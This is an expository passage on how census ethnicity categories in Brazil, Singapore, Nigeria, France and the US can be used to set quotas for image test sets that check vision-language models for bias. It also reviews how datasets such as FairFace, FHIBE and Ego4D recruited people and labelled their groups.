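"Nationality" in this sense means descent rather than citizenship, so a citizen of Estonia can give her "ethnic nationality" as Russian. This usage is common in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Questions about race come almost entirely from the Americas and from US territories in the Pacific. Ancestry differs from both nationality and race, since someone whose great-grandparents came from Poland may report Polish ancestry without considering herself Polish. Nepal's census asks about caste and ethnicity in a single question. East View's *2025 in Review* (2025) reports that India is preparing to record caste in its first census in fifteen years.

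In several countries, the census question on ethnicity depends on citizenship. In the 2000 round, Senegal's form asked citizens for their ethnicity and foreigners for their nationality, and Iraq's asked only Iraqis about ethnicity. A developer who copied the Senegalese table would count a Wolof speaker from Gambia as Gambian and her Senegalese cousin as Wolof.

The list of possible answers also affects the quotas. Brazil offers five options, while Laos used 48 codes in the 2000 round. Mongolians could tick Khalkh, the largest group, or write in another. A developer who divided 1,000 images proportionally among 48 groups could have only one or two images for the smallest. Merging groups solves that problem, but then images of just one of the original groups can fill the merged group's whole quota.

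Counting people who belong to more than one group is another difficulty. Some countries let them tick several boxes, some provide a box for "mixed", and the United Kingdom has listed particular combinations, such as "White and Black Caribbean". Suppose 60% of a population ticks only A, 30% only B and 10% both. If the statistical office counts everyone who ticked each box, A has 70% and B has 40%, which adds up to 110%. The developer must then either make "both" a group of its own or let some pictures count towards two quotas.

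Countries use different ethnic categories, which makes it hard to standardise scores between them. A Brazilian who calls himself *parda* (brown, or of mixed colour) might tick Black, Hispanic, "some other race" or several boxes in the United States. Broader labels can make the categories match, but they hide differences that matter locally. Nearly 97% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, Malay or Indian, and all of them would normally count as Asian under US categories. A test set for Singapore could therefore match the "Asian" share while showing only Chinese people.

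The United Nations Statistics Division wants countries to state in their census reports which criteria they used for ethnicity, so readers can tell what the classification means. Developers could do the same in a test set's documentation by giving the exact question and list of answers behind each ethnic group's share.

### Brazil and Singapore

Brazil's census asks people for their "colour or race". In 2022, 45.3% of people described themselves as *parda*, 43.5% as *branca* (white) and 10.2% as *preta* (black). Fewer than 1% chose *indígena*, and 0.4% chose *amarela* (literally "yellow", for people of East Asian descent). A set of 1,000 images matched to these figures would include 102 images of *preta* people. But Brazil's 2010 Statute of Racial Equality defines the Black population as everyone who answers *preta* or *parda*, so a developer who follows the statute would set a quota of 555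 images of Black people.

Both quotas use the same answers, but the choice between them matters for a bias test. If the developer fills the larger quota mainly with lighter-skinned people, the test could miss errors that affect the 10.2%. Keeping the two groups separate adds no work during collection, and the tester can still merge them afterwards. Both quotas depend on how people describe themselves, which may differ from the label a stranger would choose from a photograph.

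Singapore assigns each citizen a race, usually following the parents', and puts it on official records. The 2000 census form had 13 named options for "ethnic/dialect group", including Hokkien, Teochew, Javanese, Tamil and Eurasian, but the headline figures have only four groups. In the 2020 census, 74.3% of residents were Chinese, 13.5% Malay, 9.0% Indian and 3.2% "Others". A proportional set of 1,000 images would therefore include 32 of people from "Others", which covers Eurasians, Filipinos, Thais, Japanese people and many more. A developer could use only Eurasians for those 32 images and still match the official table.

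Singapore's stable categories make years easy to compare. They are less informative about identity, because people whose group already appears in official records tend to repeat it when asked. A Brazilian can choose a different colour in each census, so a change in a group's share of Brazil's population may come from births, migration or people describing themselves differently.

### Nigeria and France

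Nigeria's 2006 census asked for each person's state and local government area of origin. The UN counts this as a question about ethnicity, but the answers record places, so they do not distinguish between ethnic groups from the same area. Officials left direct questions about ethnicity and religion off the form after earlier censuses had led to disputes over political seats and public money.

A developer could instead give each Nigerian state its share of the images. This would probably include many ethnic groups, but it would not guarantee the right number of images from any of them. The developer would need to take particular care with people living outside their state of origin, and would need a survey or an outside estimate to check the ethnic shares.

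France collects data on birthplace and citizenship. Its data-protection law forbids most processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, but researchers can collect such data under certain exceptions, such as when people consent. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as names, geographic origin or previous nationality but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. Supporters of ethnic statistics say France needs them to detect discrimination. Opponents fear that official categories would divide the nation and stigmatise some groups.

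Data on birthplace cannot replace missing data on ethnicity. The category "born in France" includes people whose grandparents came from Algeria and people from the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. A developer could match the share of people born abroad exactly and still show only white people among those born in France. Researchers who compare countries therefore treat immigrant background and membership of an ethnic group separately, as Hoffmeyer-Zlotnik et al. (2010) do in *Measuring ethnicity in cross-national comparative survey research*.

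France has no official ethnic shares, so a test set can't match them. A developer could still include equal numbers of people from each ethnic group, but without population shares, the tester couldn't reweight the results into a national figure.

### The United States and the politics of counting

Governments have counted ethnic groups for opposite reasons. Apartheid South Africa and colonial administrations used the categories to control and exclude people, while Canada and the United States use the figures to fight discrimination. In both cases, someone has a stake in which groups are listed. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution names three "constituent" peoples, and there was political pressure to provide boxes for those three and a fourth for "other". International recommendations were to let people answer freely, and the compromise did not fully comply with them. In India, the new caste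 figures could lead to changes in the quotas for government jobs and university places, according to East View.

US categories are in dispute as well. Federal agencies follow standards set by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the 1997 standards, agencies asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) explains that many Hispanic and Middle Eastern people then ticked "some other race".

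The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 standards. The Census Bureau (2024) explained that agencies should now ask a single question about race and ethnicity, add a Middle Eastern and North African category, and collect more detailed answers. The new category would give test-set developers a population share for Middle Eastern people, whom the 1997 standards classified as white.

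But few figures use the new categories so far. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans for adopting them. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it would use the 1997 standards in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual household survey.

In September the Census Bureau went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that a count meant for dividing seats in Congress among the states should be "colorblind". The American Community Survey would still include the questions, and the Bureau could also take people's race from government records. Contreras (2026) points out in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Bureau hasn't explained how it would produce detailed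 counts without asking people to identify themselves. If it used records, each group's share would partly reflect what an agency had written down about people years earlier.

The public could comment until 2 November 2026. Contreras cites an outside analysis of 52,424 comments that found 86% opposed the overall proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public. According to Mandapat's *Counting Race* (2025), Americans in general disagree about whether the government should ask about race at all. In *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), NPR expects legal challenges to the proposal and notes that a new administration could reverse it in 2029.

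The 2020 census is the most recent full count of how Americans describe their race. The annual survey is more current, but it covers only a sample of households, so its figures for very small groups are less precise.

### Citizens, residents or users

Official tables also differ in whom they include. Singapore's ethnic shares cover only citizens and permanent residents, who numbered 4.04 million in 2020. Another 1.64 million people, nearly 29% of the total population, lived there on work passes and other temporary permits. The Chinese share of the total population would be 53% if none of them were Chinese and 82% if all of them were. A set of 1,000 images representing everyone living in Singapore could therefore need anywhere from about 530 to 820 images of Chinese people, while the official table gives 743.

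A developer of the photo-describing app should include these people because they appear in street photographs as often as anyone else. Many work on building sites or in private homes, so leaving them out would be particularly harmful in a test about occupations. If the model were meant only to check passport photographs, citizens would be the right population.

The US proposal would have a similar effect, because it would leave noncitizens without a green card (the permit for permanent residence) out of the main 2030 census results. Even if the Census Bureau still published ethnic shares, a developer would have to check whether those shares covered everyone living in the country.

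Users are a third population, and a census doesn't count them. Suppose group A makes up 70% of a country's residents and group B 30%, but only 60% of A and 20% of B have a smartphone that can run the app. Then A makes up 87.5% of potential users. If the developer set quotas by users, B's share of the images would fall from 30% to 12.5%, partly because its members are too poor to buy the phone. Quotas based on users would make little sense for the photo-describing app, whose users mostly photograph other people. For an app that describes selfies, they would give a better estimate of the overall error rate than quotas based on residents.

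The right date for the statistics can also vary. A newspaper that wants to caption photographs from the 1970s would need population figures from that period or, preferably, a sample of its own archive.

### How complete and how old the figures are

The United Nations Statistics Division reports that countries that took a census between 2015 and 2024 counted 85% of the world's population, down from 93% in the previous round. Nearly half of the countries it surveyed changed their census date, mostly because of the pandemic. Of 17 countries that held no census, 11 gave lack of money as a reason.

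A recent census can still miss people. Of 119 countries that answered a question about corrections, 57 said they did not adjust the population count before publication. An uncorrected count distorts ethnic quotas if it misses some groups more than others. NPR notes that the US Census Bureau has historically undercounted Latino residents, an error that developers repeat if they use the published shares as targets.

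### After the World Factbook

Until the CIA closed its World Factbook on 4 February 2026, anyone could look up rough ethnic shares for many countries there. The Factbook covered 258 countries and territories, according to Information Today's *The U.S. Central Intelligence Agency unexpectedly discontinued its long-standing CIA World Factbook* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agency gave no reason for the closure, though its director had promised to end programmes that did not serve its core missions. Willison (2026) complained in *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* that the CIA also took down past editions and redirected every page to the closure notice.

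The Factbook was convenient, but some of its ethnic figures came from censuses and others from estimates of different ages. For France, it listed groups without percentages. For Nigeria, older editions listed the Ijaw, a people of the Niger Delta, as 10% of the population, while later ones gave 1.8%, from a 2018 estimate. A proportional set of 1,000 images would include 100 pictures of Ijaw people using the older figure, but only 18 using the later one. No real population shrinks that fast, so at least one of the figures must have been badly wrong.

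The text was in the public domain, so anyone may republish a saved copy. It is still useful for a first look at a country, but the CIA won't update it, and a developer should trace each figure to the census or survey it came from.

National statistical offices are a better starting point. The UN also collects census results in its *Demographic Yearbook*, which saves some searching but has no figures for countries that didn't ask about ethnicity. Some offices release microdata, which are anonymous records of individuals. A developer can use them to calculate, for example, the share of women over 60 in each ethnic group. In the UN's survey on the 2020 census round, 31 of 123 countries said they released or would release microdata samples to all users, and 20 said they would release none.

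Political scientists have compiled lists that include countries without an ethnic census. One, drawn from secondary sources, covers 820 ethnic and "ethnoreligious" groups in 160 countries. It includes only groups that made up at least 1% of a country's population in the 1990s. In a test set of 1,000 images based on this list, a group that makes up 0.9% of the population would get no images instead of nine. Another dataset, Ethnic Power Relations, gives the size of groups that matter in national politics, either because someone claims to represent them or because the state discriminates against them. It suits research on civil war, and scholars often use it for that, but a test set based on it would leave out groups that have no political role but whose members a model may still misdescribe.

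### Three sets of quotas for one country

The United States shows how much the quotas can vary even with good data. The table converts the Census Bureau's published shares into quotas for 1,000 images. The first two columns use only the answers to the race question, so Hispanic people are spread across all the rows. The last column counts them as a separate group, whatever their race, as many official tables do.

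| Group | 2010 census, race only | 2020 census, race only | 2020 census, Hispanic people separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 724 | 616 | 578 |
| Black | 126 | 124 | 121 |
| Asian | 48 | 60 | 59 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Some other race | 62 | 84 | 5 |
| Two or more races | 29 | 102 | 41 |
| Hispanic | – | – | 187 |

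(The second column adds up to 999 because of rounding.)

A developer building a test set would have had good reason to use the first column in 2019 and the second by late 2021. The largest relative change is in the share of people with two or more races, which rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of this increase to better questions, coding and processing, along with demographic change. In 2020 the form invited people who ticked White or Black to write in their origins, and coders could count what they wrote as an additional race. A person could therefore move from "White" to "two or more races" without any change in how they saw their own identity.

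The total variation distance between the two race-only columns is about 0.11, so a developer would have to replace about 110 of the 1,000 images to switch from one to the other. If a model's best and worst subgroup results were 25 points apart, the switch could change its overall score by at most 2.75 points. This holds only if each label means the same thing in both years. If annotators sorted the images by the 2010 rules, some of the people they labelled White would belong under "two or more races" by the 2020 rules, and reweighting with the 2020 shares would give the wrong result.

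The last column comes from the same census as the second and is just as defensible. It includes 41 multiracial people instead of 102, and the "some other race" group nearly disappears, because most of the people in it are Hispanic. A developer could record each person's answers to the two questions separately. The tester could then calculate the overall score with each set of shares and report the difference.

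## How photo collections recruited people, and how far they missed their targets

A developer who has chosen target ethnic shares still has to find people to photograph. Researchers who build image collections for bias tests usually report where the pictures came from, the mix of people they wanted and the mix they got. Most who set a target aimed for groups of equal size. None of the collections described here uses quotas based on a country's ethnic shares, and no public test set for vision-language models seems to either, though a company could have built one for its own use.

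### Parliaments, Flickr and immigration files

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guessed people's gender from their faces. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries with many women in parliament, and they combined African and northern European countries to include both very dark and very light skin. About 45% of the politicians were women and 46% had darker skin. The software's error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

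Official portraits of politicians are convenient for comparing groups because they are public and look much alike, but they are a poor sample of a country. A tester who used the Swedish portraits to represent Sweden would get the ethnic mix that parties and voters had produced, with no children and few poor people. The portraits would also be unsuitable for a test about occupations, because everyone in them is a politician.

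FairFace, which Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo released in 2019, has 108,501 face images, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo first drew about 7,000 faces at random and had crowdworkers label them by race to get a rough idea of the mix in each country's photographs. They then drew fewer images from countries that yielded mostly white faces, and eventually stopped sampling the United States and Europe. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes FairFace as "reasonably balanced" across its seven race groups.

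This method balances the groups by choosing between countries, which makes it harder to represent any one country. Once Kärkkäinen and Joo had enough white faces from Europe, they stopped adding European faces, including those of Black and Asian Europeans.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used about 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people in its 2019 study of face recognition. Some came from applications for US immigration benefits, which listed the applicant's country of birth but not their race. The institute used birthplace as a proxy for race, so it kept only pictures of people from 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. It found that software was most likely to confuse two different people if they came from West Africa, East Africa or East Asia, and least likely if they came from Eastern Europe. The rate of such errors could differ between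 countries by a factor of 100.

The choice of countries made sense for comparing world regions, but it removes the people a national match would add. It excludes countries with large immigrant populations and treats everyone in the remaining countries as a member of the majority, so a woman born in Warsaw to Vietnamese parents would be counted as Eastern European. The applicants also wanted to live in the United States, and they may differ from those who stayed at home.

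### Paid volunteers in seven countries

Almost nobody in these collections had agreed to be in a bias test. Meta instead recorded videos of people who had consented for its Casual Conversations collection. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which has 3,011 people from several US states. The second version has 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States.

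Porgali and colleagues report who took part in the second version, but they give no target shares for the seven countries or for groups within them. Brazil and India had the most participants. India had a much higher ratio of men to women than the other countries, and its participants had a median age of 25, compared with 34 in the United States. The median age of all Indians, children included, is about 28, so Meta's Indian participants, who were all adults, were much younger than Indian adults in general.

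Nobody can check the collection's ethnic mix against a census, because Meta decided not to ask participants about their ethnicity. *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022), the plan for the collection, lists race and ethnicity among the excluded categories. Participants did give their state or region and their native language, and annotators recorded their apparent skin tone. A tester could therefore check whether the Brazilians came from all over Brazil, but not how many would call themselves *parda*.

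A collection can also be balanced by sex but not by ethnicity. *CASIA-Face-Africa* (2021), a set of African faces, is 48% male and 52% female, but Hausa people far outnumber everyone else in it. The researchers argue that this adds to the set's diversity because Hausa people live in many countries, from Sudan to Ivory Coast. That may make the set more geographically diverse, but it doesn't help a tester learn how a model treats the other ethnic groups in those countries.

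### FHIBE's target and what Sony got

The best-documented attempt to recruit people worldwide for a test set is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), from Sony's AI research division. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Participants each sent in about six photographs of themselves, which could be ones they already had, and stated their age, pronouns and ancestry. Testers can use the set for many tasks, including asking vision-language models questions.

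Sony did not try to match any population. According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, it wanted roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. FHIBE has five age bands and five ancestry regions, and with two sets of pronouns these make 50 combinations. Each region and each age band should then have about 20% of the total. The table compares this with the counts in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*:

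| Group | Count | Share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African ancestry | 5,249 | 48% | 20% |
| Asian ancestry | 4,362 | 40% | 20% |
| European ancestry | 929 | 8% | 20% |
| Ancestry in the Americas | 713 | 7% | 20% |
| Oceanian ancestry | 96 | 1% | 20% |
| Aged 18–29 | 6,057 | 55% | 20% |
| Aged 30–39 | 2,468 | 23% | 20% |
| Aged 40–49 | 1,031 | 9% | 20% |
| Aged 50–59 | 901 | 8% | 20% |
| Aged 60 or over | 484 | 4% | 20% |

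(A picture of two participants counts twice, which makes 10,941 in all. The ancestry shares add up to more than 100% because people could name several regions.)

Only pronouns came close to the target, with 46% "she" and 53% "he". The total variation distance from equal shares is about 0.45 for ancestry and 0.38 for age, so Sony would have had to replace nearly half of the pictures to balance the ancestry regions. A tester could instead discard pictures until every region had as few as Oceania, which would leave 480 pictures.

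Results for the small groups are also imprecise. At about six pictures per person, the 96 pictures of people with Oceanian ancestry show perhaps 16 people. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, and pictures of the same person are as similar as in the earlier design-effect example (*ρ* = 0.3), the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for Oceania and 2 for Africa.

FHIBE's makeup also looks different when you group its pictures by where people took them. Xiang and colleagues compare FHIBE with other collections, including COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, and FACET, which Meta built for bias tests. The last column gives rough shares of the world's population for comparison.

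| Where the pictures come from | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET | COCO | World population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 59% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 49.8% | 34.2% | 9% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 42.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 8% |
| North America | 6.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 48.3% | 5% |

(The figures for FACET and COCO are estimates.)

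Xiang and colleagues present FHIBE's large African share as a strength. It can help testers find failures that other collections would miss, since more than 80% of COCO's pictures come from Europe and North America. But an unweighted average over FHIBE mostly reflects how a model performs on young people in Africa and Asia.

### Why the recruits were mostly young, African and Asian

Hutiri and Hoag attribute the uneven result to the "crowdsourced data collection process" without saying which parts of the process were responsible. Nobody has measured how much each recruitment rule contributed, but the datasheet gives enough detail to see whom the rules favoured.

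Sony left the recruiting to data vendors, companies that pay large numbers of online workers for small tasks. It considered ten vendors, tried out six and selected four, three of which supplied the images. It judged them on cost, speed and the diversity of their workers. Each vendor had to meet diversity requirements for its pictures as a whole, so it could fall short in one group while finding plenty of people in another. The vendors reported that older people were hard to find, and offered older participants more money.

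Participants also had to understand English. Sony provided all project materials in English, and vendors gave everyone a test of three multiple-choice questions, such as which of three words means the same as "significant". People needed two correct answers to pass and could take the test twice. If all the questions had three options, someone guessing at random would pass about 45% of the time with two attempts. The test was therefore a weak check that people could read the consent form, but the English instructions would have put off many people before they reached the test.

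These language rules favour countries where many people use English at school or work, such as Nigeria, Kenya, India and the Philippines. They can't fully explain Europe's small share, since English is common in much of northern Europe. A language rule could do more harm in a set meant for one country. A developer who recruited Peruvians in English, or even in Spanish, would miss people who speak only Quechua, and filling the Quechua quota with bilingual people from Lima would hide their absence.

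Pay may also have affected where vendors recruited. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that. Because the minimum is lower in poorer countries, pictures are cheaper there, which gives vendors a reason to recruit there. Of the images, 71.5% came from countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, 11.5% from high-income countries and only 0.3% from low-income countries. Most low-income countries are in Africa, so although FHIBE has many African pictures, almost none show people from the continent's poorest countries.

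Some of Sony's ethical rules probably narrowed the pool as well. To avoid pressure on participants, Sony told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others and not to give participants more than ordinary technical support when they signed up. Researchers trying to reach a small rural community would normally rely on both referral rewards and hands-on help. Participants also needed pictures taken with a digital camera or phone that had at least eight megapixels and was released in 2011 or later.

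### The places Sony excluded

Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Hutiri and Hoag don't give the reasons. The four states were probably excluded because of legal risk, since all of them have privacy laws that cover biometric data such as face measurements.

People living in mainland China, who make up nearly 30% of Asia's population, could not take part in FHIBE. People of Chinese ancestry could take part if they lived elsewhere, but pictures taken in Singapore or Toronto don't show how people dress and work in Chengdu. The regional total doesn't reveal this gap, because FHIBE still has twice its intended share of people with Asian ancestry.

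The four states had 27% of the US population in the 2020 census, but 49% of its Hispanic residents and 46% of those who ticked only "Asian". Even a perfect random sample of the other states would be about 13% Hispanic, compared with 18.7% for the whole country. A developer could fill the rest of a national quota with Hispanic people from Florida and New York, but the set would then contain too many people of Cuban and Puerto Rican origin and too few of Mexican origin.

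Like Casual Conversations v2, FHIBE includes only adults. Census tables of ethnicity usually cover all ages, so a developer with an adult-only set should calculate each group's share of the adult population. These shares will differ from the all-ages shares where one ethnic group has a higher proportion of children than another.

### Rejected pictures and their cost

The vendors delivered 28,703 images, and Sony kept 36% of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It also removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because it suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. The final collection includes 1,981 people.

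Reviewers looked for signs of fraud, such as a landmark that contradicted the stated location, and searched for the pictures online. An automated search led to the removal of 70 people. After all these removals, reviewers checked a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures from 14 of them (3.5%) online. This doesn't prove that those 14 were frauds, because the rightful owner of a picture may have posted it.

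The removals made the set less balanced. People in the removed pictures were more likely to be older, to have lighter skin and to have European, American or Oceanian ancestry, and most of these groups were already too small. Xiang and colleagues suggest that higher pay for hard-to-find groups gave people a reason to send in strangers' pictures. A developer using census quotas would create the same incentive by paying extra for the last few members of a small group. The developer should count only accepted pictures towards a quota and expect to collect more spares for some groups than for others.

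Sony paid about $308,500 for the images, or $10.75 for each one delivered. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost around $450,000 more, not including the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At the same price and rejection rate, a national set of 1,000 images would require about 2,800 deliveries and cost about $30,000 before checking. Sony's fixed costs were higher than its bill for the images, so separate sets for 20 countries would be much cheaper if they shared forms and software.

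### Consent and withdrawal

Everyone in FHIBE signed a form consenting to the publication of their pictures and the use of personal data such as ancestry. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony aims to process a withdrawal request within 30 days. It then releases a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one.

If possible, Sony replaces a withdrawn picture with one of a person who shares the same main traits, such as pronouns, age group and ancestry region. This keeps the totals in the regional table steady but not the mix of countries. A picture of a Ghanaian man in his twenties could replace one of a Kenyan man the same age. In a national set, the replacement would have to show someone from the same ethnic group in the same country.

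Replacing withdrawn pictures also works best for groups that had more pictures than required, which need replacements least. Sony used a random selection of those groups' pictures, so it should have spares. For groups that fell short, Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony included every picture that passed its checks. Each participant could submit up to ten pictures, so one person's withdrawal could remove a tenth of the pictures showing people with Oceanian ancestry.

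A proportional composition makes this worse. In the earlier margin-of-error example, group D had 20 of 1,000 images. At six images per person, three or four people would supply all 20, and losing one of them would remove more than a quarter of the group's images. A developer could limit the loss by taking one picture from each person and keeping a few consenting members of every small group in reserve.

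Withdrawals also affect comparisons over time. If a tester runs one model on an old version of FHIBE and its successor model on a new version, the scores come from slightly different sets of people. To compare the models, the tester would have to run the older one again on the new version.

### Using FHIBE for a single country

FHIBE averages 24 people per country, far too few to represent a nation's ethnic groups, and it doesn't record those groups. Participants gave an ancestry region and, if they wished, a subregion such as Western Africa, which includes Yoruba, Igbo, Wolof and Akan people. Sony considered race and ethnicity too inconsistent between countries to use in a worldwide set.

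Even the subregion counts need careful reading, because Xiang and colleagues counted anyone who gave only "Africa" as their ancestry in all five African subregions. A Moroccan who gave that answer would also be counted in Southern Africa.

People in different countries may also send in different kinds of pictures. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, software that outlines people in photographs did better on pictures from Angola than from Morocco. The Angolan pictures tended to show people closer to the camera, with more of the body visible (a median of 30 visible body points compared with 25). The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* concludes that such country rankings may reflect the pictures more than any bias in the software.

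Pictures from volunteers can also make a model look better than it is. Participants in FHIBE usually stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models scored higher on FHIBE than on collections from the web. Even if a developer recruited volunteers to match a country's ethnic shares exactly, the test could still underestimate the overall error rate of a photo-describing app, because blind users will often send it blurred or badly framed pictures.

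Sony's terms of use also prohibit testers from using the set to evaluate software that sorts people into categories by their biometric data. Developers of such software, which Article 10 of the EU AI Act will cover, will need other test data.

### Brazilian politicians in census categories

The closest thing to a national test set comes from Brazil, and it again shows politicians. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a face recognition test set that uses the Brazilian census categories. When Brazilians register as candidates, they declare their colour or race to the electoral court and submit a portrait. The team gathered 70,861 of these portraits and found public videos of 5,103 of the politicians. They cut each video to 30 seconds and used software to pick out faces that resembled the politician's portrait. Reviewers then checked every frame, which left 547,519 images.

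Diano and colleagues cite the ethnic shares from the 2022 census but did not select politicians to match them. The mix depends on who won office and whose videos were online, and they warn that some groups may be underrepresented. A tester could draw a proportional sample from the set because its labels use the census categories, but a sample of 5,103 people would include only about 31 indigenous people and 20 *amarela* people.

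Politicians may also declare a different category from the one they would give a census-taker. Diano and colleagues note that electoral quotas and public funding rules could influence their choice.

In one test, a face-recognition model had to match each video frame to the right portrait. It matched 95.4% of all frames correctly, but only 19.1% of those classed as hard, which made up 5% of the total. On the hard frames, it did best with white politicians, less well with Black and *parda* politicians, whose results were similar, and worst with *amarela* and indigenous politicians. In another test, the model also had to detect when a person had no portrait in the collection, and this time it did best with indigenous politicians.

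Comparing groups only on hard frames could hide part of the gap, because of how Diano and colleagues defined "hard". They classed a frame as hard if face-recognition software found little similarity between it and the portrait. If the software works less well for one group, more of that group's frames are classed as hard, including some that a person would find easy.

The videos could supply images of Brazilians with known census categories for testing a vision-language model, though nearly all would show people in the same line of work. Diano and colleagues share the set on request for academic research only, so a company preparing to release an app in Brazil would have to recruit its own participants.

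## How the people in an image are assigned to a group

A developer who wants 102 pictures of *preta* Brazilians can't check the quota until someone decides which pictures count. The people in the pictures can state their own group, or annotators can judge it from how those people look. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, can also assign groups from appearance. Some developers use a proxy instead, such as birthplace or skin tone.

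Self-reported and perceived groups can differ without either being a mistake. A woman may tick *parda* on a census form and look white to everyone who sees her photograph. Her own answer should be compared with the census, but her appearance matters more if a model treats people differently because of how they look. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) say in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that the choice between the two kinds of label should depend on whether the tester is interested in people's identities or in how others perceive them.

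### Asking the people in the pictures

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that FHIBE participants stated their own ancestry and that annotators did not label race or ethnicity. Sony could measure how consistently annotators described a hairstyle, because several people could look at the same picture. It could not do this for self-reported ancestry, so it checked those answers only for systematic errors. Self-report also fails if someone submits a stranger's picture, which Sony suspected had happened in many cases.

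Some people prefer not to report their ethnicity. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of first-person video from 931 people who wore cameras in nine countries. Of the 82 participants in the United Kingdom, 30 did not report their ethnicity. Many of the same laboratories later produced Ego-Exo4D, which adds video from fixed cameras. Of its 90 participants in Philadelphia, 43 chose "prefer not to say". If members of one group refuse more often than others, a set that meets its quotas can appear to miss them.

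Both projects published a separate table of participants for each place. Grauman and colleagues explain that ethnic groupings were more detailed in some places than in others. The categories could also change between the two projects in the same country:

| Country | Ego4D | Ego-Exo4D |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Hispanic/Latin 62, White 4, Black 1, mixed 1, no answer 1 | Mixed 104, White 38, Black or Afro-Colombian 7, Palenquero 1, Raizal 1, no answer 23 |
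| India | Southern India 108, Northern 15, Eastern 10, Western 5 | Asian (Indian) 95 |
| Singapore | Chinese 26, Singaporean 12, Indian 1, Malayan 1 | Chinese 65, Indian 3, Singaporean 2, Indian/Chinese 2, no answer 17 |
| Japan | Asian (Japanese) 81 | Asian (Japanese) 45 |

The same university recruited both Colombian groups. In Ego4D, 90% of the Colombian participants were "Hispanic/Latin" and 6% were white. "Hispanic/Latin" is a useful label in the United States, but it hardly distinguishes one Colombian from another. The later table does not have that category, and it lists 60% of participants as mixed and 22% as white. The participants were different people, but such a large difference probably comes mostly from the change in categories. The later table also has separate categories for the Palenquero and Raizal, two Afro-Colombian communities with their own languages.

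In Singapore, Ego4D recorded nationality, so its 26 "Chinese" participants may be citizens of China. In the later table, 65 people gave their ethnicity as Chinese and two gave "Singaporean", which is not a category in Singapore's official ethnic statistics. Participants in Vancouver described themselves in their own words. Their answers included "Chinese" (26 people), "Asian" (9) and "South Asian" (2), so a tester would have to decide what "Asian" meant before comparing the group with a Canadian census. A developer can avoid most of these problems by copying the question and the list of answers from the census that supplies the quotas.

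### What annotators see

Many photo collections come from the web, where researchers can't easily ask the people in the pictures. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had crowdworkers label 35,347 people in a set of web images that developers use to train vision-language models. Three workers judged each person from a cropped picture. For ethnicity, they chose from FairFace's seven groups, "other" and "unsure". The table shows how often they agreed on the training images:

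| Label | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Ethnicity | 50.9% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 27.1% | 86.3% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.59 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ethnicity, the figures imply that two workers picked at random gave the same answer about 64% of the time. But workers labelled most people White, so they would have matched about 39% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.41.

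Garcia and colleagues used the majority's answer and marked the remaining tenth of people as "disagreement". A developer who dropped that tenth would lose the people who were hardest to classify, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of the population.

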